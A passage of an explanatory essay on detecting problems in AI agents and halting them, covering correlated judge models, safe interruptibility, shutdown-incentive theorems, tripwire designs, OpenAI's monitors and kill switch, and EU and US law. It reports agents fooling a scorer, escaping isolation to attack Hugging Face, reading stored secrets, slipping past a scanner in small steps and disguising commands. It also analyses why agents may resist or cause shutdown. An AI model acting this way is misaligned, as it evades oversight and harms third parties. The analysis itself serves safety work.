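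Some of this agreement may be harmless. If an exam's answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and it will count as a shared error, making strong models look more alike than they are. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from an agent's commands. But a wrong answer key can't easily explain why judges favour models that resemble them, and recent work on judges has found similar problems.

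Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a panel of ten judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. That sounds low, but they calculate that the ten judges provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives nearly the same figure. With n judges and an average correlation r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

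As n grows, this approaches 1/r, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another type of automated judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and errors remained correlated with the vendors' more expensive versions. The cause is not established, but possibilities include similar training, overly literal reading of the instructions and disagreement among the people whose ratings served as the standard.

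The owner should therefore test her judge on harmful commands that her own agent has proposed, as well as on staged ones. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. If the judge misses 1% of staged incidents but 30% of the agent's real mistakes, she should use only the 30% in her calculation.

### When unfamiliar data misleads both

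Distribution shift can make two learned systems fail at the same time. Suppose the agent and the judge both learned mostly from American records, which put the month before the day. The company then buys a British firm and adds its customers to the table. One of these customers last bought something on 3 September 2026, recorded as 03/09/2026. The agent reads this as 9 March, concludes that the customer has been inactive for half a year, and proposes deleting the account. The judge misreads the date the same way and approves the deletion.

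Neither system had to malfunction for this to happen, and each may have done very well on American records. The natural remedy is a third program that detects unfamiliar inputs and halts the agent or calls the owner, but it normally has to learn from familiar inputs alone because nobody has a representative collection of unfamiliar ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs. They call the task learnable if, given enough familiar examples, the detector gets as close as we like to the best rule available to it, whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive later. They proved that this is impossible under several ordinary conditions.

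One is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a detector measures only how much of the table a command changes, and familiar commands are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Now consider two companies whose commands are half familiar and half unfamiliar:

- In company 1, every unfamiliar command changes between 60% and 80% of the table. The best rule accepts everything up to 20% and makes no errors.
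- In company 2, every unfamiliar command changes between 10% and 15%. The best rule rejects that range, because four out of five commands in it are unfamiliar.

The familiar examples are the same in both companies, so the detector learns the same rule in both. If the rule accepts commands between 10% and 15%, the detector fails badly in company 2, and if the rule rejects them, the detector halts harmless work in company 1. Adding familiar examples can't help, because they don't show which company the detector is in.

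Fang and colleagues also proved that the task can be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector can draw only boundaries of limited complexity. They found cases where it is learnable, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough.

These theorems concern detectors that must cope with every kind of unfamiliar input, so they don't rule out detecting a particular kind that the owner has thought of. A rule that holds any command affecting customers outside the United States would have caught the British date. The rule wouldn't have needed to learn anything, but someone would have had to realise that foreign records might cause trouble.

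### When checking is easier than doing

Defenders of learned checkers can reply that a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 takes some searching, but confirming that 101 × 103 = 10,403 takes one multiplication. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise for tasks whose solutions are easier to validate than to produce.

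Parts of the clean-up are like this. An agent merging 4,000 pairs of records has to decide repeatedly which address is newer and which phone number is right, but the checker can confirm that no order has disappeared just by comparing the order numbers before and after. This comparison is simple enough that the checker might do it perfectly, and it doesn't depend on understanding anything the agent might misunderstand.

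Recognising danger can also be easier than doing the job well, because a checker only has to reject dangerous commands, not find the best one. The person who blocked catastrophic moves in the Atari games, for example, didn't need to be good at the games.

The advantage disappears when the checker has to answer the same question as the agent. The judges in the exam experiment had no answer key, so they needed much the same knowledge to mark an answer as to give one. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that shares another model's mistake marks it as correct, so it overrates models weaker than itself. Similarly, if the agent and the judge both have to decide whether a customer will come back, the judge has no easier way to find out.

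The owner can move some of R5 into the easier category by making the agent supply evidence. For each deletion, the agent might have to cite a written request to close the account or a bill unpaid for two years. A program can then look up the request or the bill in the company's own records. This works only if the agent can't create the evidence itself. It prevents the agent from deleting accounts without evidence, but it would also block the deletion of many dead accounts that have no such record. The rule covers only deletions.

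### Learning from interruptions

So far the agent has made its mistakes without reacting to the checker, but an agent that is still learning can change its behaviour in response to being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more and earns a larger reward, but when it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may then learn to stay inside, because trips outside often end without a reward. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has changed what it learns about its job.

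They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the targets are:

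- Q-learning: the reward just received + the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′ in the new situation s′
- Sarsa: the reward just received + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually comes next

Suppose the clean-up agent can either merge duplicates for a reward of 6, or prepare a list of dead accounts for no reward and then delete them for a reward of 10. The checker interrupts half of the deletions by making the agent wait instead, which earns nothing and ends the job.

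With Q-learning, preparing the list is worth 10, because the target uses the best next action even when the checker prevents it. With Sarsa, the next action is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so preparing the list is worth only 5. The Sarsa agent therefore switches to merging and stops preparing deletions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa corrects this. The changed version uses the action the agent would have taken without the interruption.

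Their proof requires the agent to keep trying all its actions often enough, so interruptions can't be certain from the start. The proof also treats an interruption as a change to the agent's action. If the checker instead lets the deletion happen and then reverses both the deletion and the reward, Q-learning will also learn from the lower reward.

Ignoring interruptions during training has the same drawback as training behind a shield that replaces unsafe actions. The agent doesn't learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the checker has to stay. Many methods for training language models by reward are closer to Sarsa because they learn from what happened in each run. If interrupted runs score badly, such a method reinforces whatever makes interruptions rarer, even if it doesn't make the system behave better. More generally, training a system against a checker can teach the system to hide what the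 checker detects.

### Reasons to influence the stop

An agent that plans ahead might influence whether it is stopped, even if it has never been stopped before. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about when this would happen. His agent has a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to prevent people from pressing it (which lowers the probability of a press), or try to cause them to press it (which raises the probability).

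Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the press, and one that prefers the button pressed will reliably choose to cause it. This requires six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a better chance of getting what it prefers, and doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. In this theorem, the agent also gives up nothing by interfering.

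An agent that didn't care whether anyone pressed the button would escape this result, but the Second Theorem shows that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. He compares six short runs, one for each number of facts from 0 to 5, with six long runs that cover the same range. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to the short run. Each short run can therefore be matched by at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons. In the other 30 or more it has a preference, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

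This theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will also give something up to cause or prevent shutdown. Suppose an agent scores 6 in the first hour and 4 in the second, written ⟨6, 4⟩. If it is at all patient, it will accept some trade, such as ⟨5, 7⟩ over ⟨6, 4⟩. If it also prefers ⟨6, 4⟩ to ⟨6, shutdown⟩, it must prefer ⟨5, 7⟩ to ⟨6, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up a point in the first hour to avoid being shut down in the second. An agent that prefers shutdown will similarly give up points to bring it about. More patient agents will give up more, and useful agents generally need patience.

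Thornley doesn't think developers can rely on training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, because they couldn't be confident that the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of interference. He is instead exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between a shorter and a longer run even if one became slightly better.

The theorems show what follows if an agent has preferences of this kind. They don't show that training produces such an agent, and a language model's behaviour may be too inconsistent to meet their conditions. The theorems also matter only if the agent can affect whether it is stopped. Thornley's example of a system that can't is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which may play superbly but can't prevent its makers from turning it off.

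R1 is equally safe from the agent's preferences if the agent can't reach the clock or the halt. But an agent can influence a judge model without touching the model's program, because the agent's wording and the order of its commands may affect the verdict. An agent that preferred to be shut down could also set off the checker on purpose, which would look like a series of false alarms.

### Making shutdown the goal

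Most proposals try to remove the agent's reasons for influencing whether it is stopped, but Conitzer's tripwire design, described earlier, makes shutdown the agent's primary goal. The agent can reach the off switch only by escaping from a deliberately weak inner sandbox. In Thornley's terms, it tries to cause the shutdown button to be pressed, but its developers have arranged for that to happen before it becomes dangerous.

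The inner sandbox can have several exits. If developers fear that an AI could manipulate people, they might include puzzles about what people believe and want, and make solving them easier than manipulating a real person. An AI that solved them would gain access to the switch.

Conitzer states four assumptions that would make the design work. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set such that:

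1. the weaker set is enough to escape from the inner sandbox;
2. developers will at some point test an AI whose abilities lie between the two sets, and finish testing it before they try anything stronger;
3. that AI will immediately escape and press the switch;
4. the developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds the dangerous AI, because an earlier one would have shut itself down and the developers would have stopped. But each assumption is demanding. The second, for example, fails if abilities jump from harmless to dangerous.

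Even the wording of the goal causes difficulties. An AI whose goal is to have the switch pressed might find a way to press it without shutting down. One whose goal is to be shut down might choose a destructive method, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Conitzer suggests combining the two into the goal of shutting down by pressing the switch. He also considers an AI that reasons about other AIs in the same position. It might delay its own shutdown to help them reach theirs, in the hope that they would do the same for it. This is very speculative, but he points out that the design is meant for AIs whose reasoning people may misjudge.

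If the AI worked well for years, people might come to depend on it. A change in the world, such as a published discovery, might then show it how to escape. Earlier versions might shut down for the same reason, leaving nothing to replace it. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI finds either immediately or never.

A more ordinary objection is that the AI might waste time looking for the switch. Conitzer thinks developers could set things up so that the AI soon does better by giving up the search and working. He also describes a version in which shutdown is the AI's only goal and the developers promise it in return for good work. In the overnight job, they would shut the agent down once the database is clean. The agent would then gain by getting the checker for R4 to accept the work as finished, and adding a full stop to 4,000 names would still be a much quicker way to do that than merging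 the records.

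## From alarm to halt

A checker can notice real trouble at a sensible trigger level and still fail, because the harm is complete before the system stops. After the first sign of trouble, the checker has to raise an alarm, a person or program has to decide to stop, and the stop has to take effect. It comes in time only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_halt < t_harm

where t_harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when nobody can undo the harm. Because only the total counts, speeding up one part may achieve little. If people take an hour to decide, cutting the halt from 35 seconds to nothing shortens the total by about 1%.

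An escalator accident shows that deciding to stop can take up nearly all the time between alarm and halt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The danger was visible at once, and the button would have stopped the escalator within seconds.

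No arrangement that waits for a person can stop a bulk deletion that takes under a second. But if the database hides deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, t_harm becomes 30 days, and an owner who checks the results the next morning can still restore the accounts.

A speed limit helps in a different way, by capping what the agent can destroy before it stops:

loss ≤ deletions per hour × hours until the halt

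At one deletion every nine seconds, the agent could still delete 3,000 dead accounts in seven and a half hours. If it started deleting active accounts instead and the response took an hour, the owner would lose at most 400 of them.

### OpenAI's hour

OpenAI published a timetable for this kind of response in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, the process has four stages:

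1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings the activity to light.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

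The last stage puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. This works like a very low trigger level, because staff must pause the work even if they think the alarm is probably false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. That is a substantial expense, but investigating an incident can also be expensive. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

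If every stage takes its full allowance, the pause comes about an hour after the system detects a problem. That hour includes a target of 30 minutes for the alert, but not any delay before detection. An hour is fast enough for an attack that takes days to develop, but far too slow for a bulk deletion.

The response to an incident in September was slower than the timetable. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a research model that got past the internet restrictions in its training sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI wrote of "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A reviewer who believes a run will stop automatically has a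 reason to wait, so a partly automatic process can be slower than one that everybody knows is manual.

### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central switch for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the maximum delay between a decision to stop and the end of model output.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which Control Room gives each research job an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark its number as terminated, and the engine then rejects the job's requests.

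The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change all the time. It also fails closed, meaning that the engine refuses every request if Control Room breaks down. The off switch in Hemingway's blog post, by contrast, let an agent continue when its flag was missing.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the system doesn't have to check again for every request. A job that has just lost its permission can presumably keep running until the stored answer expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

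CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives an instruction, so they don't include the time taken to notice a problem and decide to stop the job. The job's other software may also keep running after the model stops producing output, just as a deletion already under way on the database server would continue after the clean-up agent stopped. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, or figures for how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms.

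Control Room could remove the half-hour in which people decide, because a monitoring system can give the instruction directly. OpenAI says it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and it is also working on a way to end evaluations if the people it pages don't respond quickly. With autonomous shutdown, every false alarm about a severe problem would halt a job, so the trigger would have to be set much more carefully than one that only pages somebody.

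### Pausing before anyone decides

An easier way to keep human decisions from delaying a halt is to pause the system while a person decides what to do. OpenAI built a monitor that does this for a model that could work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the company had suspended internal use of the model because the model kept looking for ways around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within. In one case, a scanner blocked the model, and the model got around it by taking steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

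The monitor therefore reads the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue. The user's thinking time no longer counts against the deadline, because the model does nothing while she decides. A false alarm delays the work by a few minutes if the user is at her desk. If the owner of the clean-up agent is asleep when a false alarm pauses it at one in the morning, the agent stays idle for the rest of the night.

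To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

These results are encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI gives no numbers for catches or false alarms. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again in each replay. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out before running, so it should count as a serious miss.

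### Three weeks of alerts

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented test of whether an AI company's alarms lead to a halt. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards its products use so they wouldn't hide the models' full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

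Many of the agents were stuck on tasks with no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. These agents, like the database agent faced with the father and son, had no honest way to finish, but they rarely gave up. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

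The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for open network connections | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run needn't stop |
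| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to an internal service | They rebuilt the service and removed the agents' access, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI didn't know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face contained the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

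The security tool monitored computers and networks, not the models' reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company hadn't switched them on for these evaluations.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face, so even a very slow halt would have been in time. The alert was correct, and the staff traced it to the right evaluation, but they decided to let the evaluation run. A faster detector or switch would have changed nothing. Their decision is easier to understand given that a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. The same signal from an accounting program would have been much more alarming.

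On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm, and one solved its assigned challenge three minutes before staff began to intervene. A checker is less independent than it looks if an agent can get its passwords, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents used these credentials to disable the tool.

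The halt continued after 17:37. A single run may take seconds to stop, but OpenAI took ten days to stop every copy, partly because it had to find them all. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the models' family, and stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. It then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

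OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent but didn't know who was responsible. METR also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and doesn't know why, so some of the agents may have stopped for reasons unrelated to an alarm.

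METR's investigators had access to the records of more than a thousand agents, but their work did not cover OpenAI's response. The times of the alerts and the reasons for the decisions come from OpenAI's account. That account is unflattering in places, which gives it some credibility.

### Whether the new arrangement would have worked

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that its attack on another company, using a leaked password, was "potentially outside intended scope", but continued the attack.

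Still, it is much easier to detect an attack after studying it. For its review of the incident, OpenAI improved the monitors specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour. METR also found that in about 7% of the records it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised which command it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different logs, but a monitor that read the disguised version would be judging commands that never ran.

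Responding within an hour would have been fast enough at several points. An agent found working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July, about 19 hours before the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers. But the agents shared the stolen credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after that leak. If staff had taken an hour to pause the one agent that raised the alarm, hundreds of others could already have had what it found. Staff would then have had to stop the whole group, which requires a list of everything running. Control Room now provides such a list for OpenAI's research jobs.

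I think the change in the default matters more than the better monitor. Under the August rule, the staff on 27 June would have had to prove the alarm false, which they couldn't have done because it was true. But the rule applies only if the monitor classifies an alert as a likely violation of a critical boundary, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not have qualified.

### When stopping does harm

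A quick halt isn't always safe. Perez distinguishes stopping an escalator, which is simple, from shutting down a process plant, such as a chemical works, where operators have to take steps in the right order. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops suddenly.

When the contents of a chemical reactor give off heat, cutting all the power stops both the pumps that supply the raw materials and the pumps that cool the reactor. The materials already inside keep reacting and heating up, and the vessel may burst. A planned shutdown closes off the supply first and keeps the cooling and stirring going until the reaction dies down. The operators release the pressure and switch off the pumps only after that.

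Engineers also prepare for the power failing before anyone can follow the plan. They fit the supply valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails, and the cooling valve with a spring that opens it. Even if every computer has failed, the plant then moves towards a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm.

A paused system keeps its memory and can resume later, so a false alarm wastes little work. But pausing is safe only if everything around the system can wait too. A paused writing assistant does no harm, but a paused car blocks a lane, and a paused clean-up agent may keep customers' records locked.

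A planned sequence takes longer, and that time is part of t_halt. If a reactor needs twenty minutes to cool down, the checker has to act at least twenty minutes before the danger point, when the evidence is weaker. A safer halt therefore tends to cause more false alarms. The F-16's collision system limits this increase because its recovery takes only seconds.

### The car that pulled over

A planned sequence can also be wrong for the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles described these events when it suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

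Pulling over is usually sensible when a journey goes wrong, since a car at the kerb is safer than one in a traffic lane. But a Cruise car pulled over with somebody beneath it. Its software had registered a collision but misjudged it as a side impact, and didn't account for the person under the car. Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

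The first stop had been correct. The harm came from the software's second step, which was meant to make the stop safer. But staying still after a collision isn't always safe either, for example on a railway crossing. The safe state depends on the surroundings, and the software has to assess them with the same sensors that may have just failed to identify a crash correctly.

### A shutdown sequence for the database agent

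The clean-up job is more forgiving because the database doesn't move while the checker works out what to do. A reasonable sequence would be to:

1. refuse any new command from the agent;
2. cancel jobs that the agent has already started on the database server;
3. undo any half-finished merge;
4. release the records that the agent has locked;
5. cancel its passwords and payment card;
6. save the record of what it did and wake the owner.

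The checker needs its own access to the database to unlock the records, because it can't rely on the agent to do it. If the checker cancelled the agent's passwords first and had none of its own, the records might stay locked until morning.

Database transactions can handle the third step. A transaction groups changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the loop puts each merge in a transaction, halting the agent halfway through a merge leaves both records as they were, and no orders lose their customer. Killing the process, the owner's simplest way to halt the agent, is then fairly safe because someone chose the safe state before the job began.

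This sequence cannot recall a message the agent has already sent. A transaction covers changes inside the database, so if the agent has emailed 500 customers to say their accounts are closed, the checker can only stop it from emailing more.

### Is a button always too late?

Arnold and Scheutz would put most of the effort into finding problems before any alarm, and would keep an emergency button only as one form of backup. In *The “big red button” is too late*, they criticise proposals for such buttons, including the work on safely interruptible agents. They grant that a button might work as designed and that the AI might not resist it, but they object that the proposals don't explain how anyone would detect that the system was going wrong, or how much damage it would do before somebody pressed the button.

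They propose an "ethical core", a program that runs beneath the AI on the same hardware and is out of its reach. It would work as follows:

1. At irregular intervals, the core copies the AI while the original carries on working.
2. It puts the copy in a simulation that the copy can't tell from the real world.
3. It presents a situation that tests some rule and has a known right answer.
4. If the copy passes, the core discards it. If the copy fails, the core takes over the original's controls, brings the machine into an orderly state and shuts it down.

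Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot whose task is to report as many wounded people as possible. It learns that it can report more by wounding healthy people. The core could detect this in a simulation before the robot hurt anyone.

This would improve the timing, because the checker can detect a dangerous tendency before it leads to a dangerous act. But the time between tests counts toward t_detect. If the core tests the robot about once an hour, a robot that goes wrong just after a test may have nearly an hour to act on what it has learned.

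The method also depends on the AI not recognising the test. Arnold and Scheutz point to Volkswagen, whose engineers made cars reduce their emissions when the software detected an official test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried hard to work out how OpenAI would score them. Their behaviour shows that some systems now reason about their examiners without anyone asking them to, but it doesn't show that a hidden test would fail, because these agents knew they were taking a test.

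Arnold and Scheutz argue that the tester has a lasting advantage, however intelligent the AI is, because a computer can easily generate a difficult situation along with its solution, while finding the solution from scratch is hard. But the generator works out the right answers from rules that somebody still has to write, which brings back the original problem for R5. Arnold and Scheutz also accept that passing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though they regard it as a very high bar.

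They are right that a button can't detect a problem or decide whether to stop. Their title makes a stronger claim, which the July incident doesn't support, because pressing a button on 27 June would have been in plenty of time. Whether a button is too late depends on how fast the harm develops.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The reference to a safe state implies that stopping can be dangerous. But as Perez observes, requirements like this one rarely specify who may stop the system and when, or what counts as a safe state. An owner could apparently meet the stop requirement itself by installing a button,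 even if no one ever used it.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill in early October 2026. Perez reported on 4 October that Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems and that state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures instead. As IT Brew describes it, the bill would require developers to have a way to stop their systems but wouldn't specify when to use it.

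Governments can still halt an AI system without such a law, though not always precisely. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. It was clear enough who should lose access, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody. Full access did not return until 1 July.

Perez surveyed forty laws and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. He also proposes emergency powers for governments and access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators.

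He also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for physical harms and for agents was mostly the technical means to halt the system. For economic, informational and social harms, it was mostly legal or institutional, such as somebody with the authority to act. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents, and such models can make the same mistakes, so the exact proportions may be off.

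Legislators could reasonably leave the stopping condition out of a statute. The right trigger for a reactor would not suit a hiring program, and they would have to revise any list of triggers each time the technology changed. Fire laws usually refer to a technical standard for smoke alarms, and a law on AI could do the same, but nobody has written a standard for a rule like R5.
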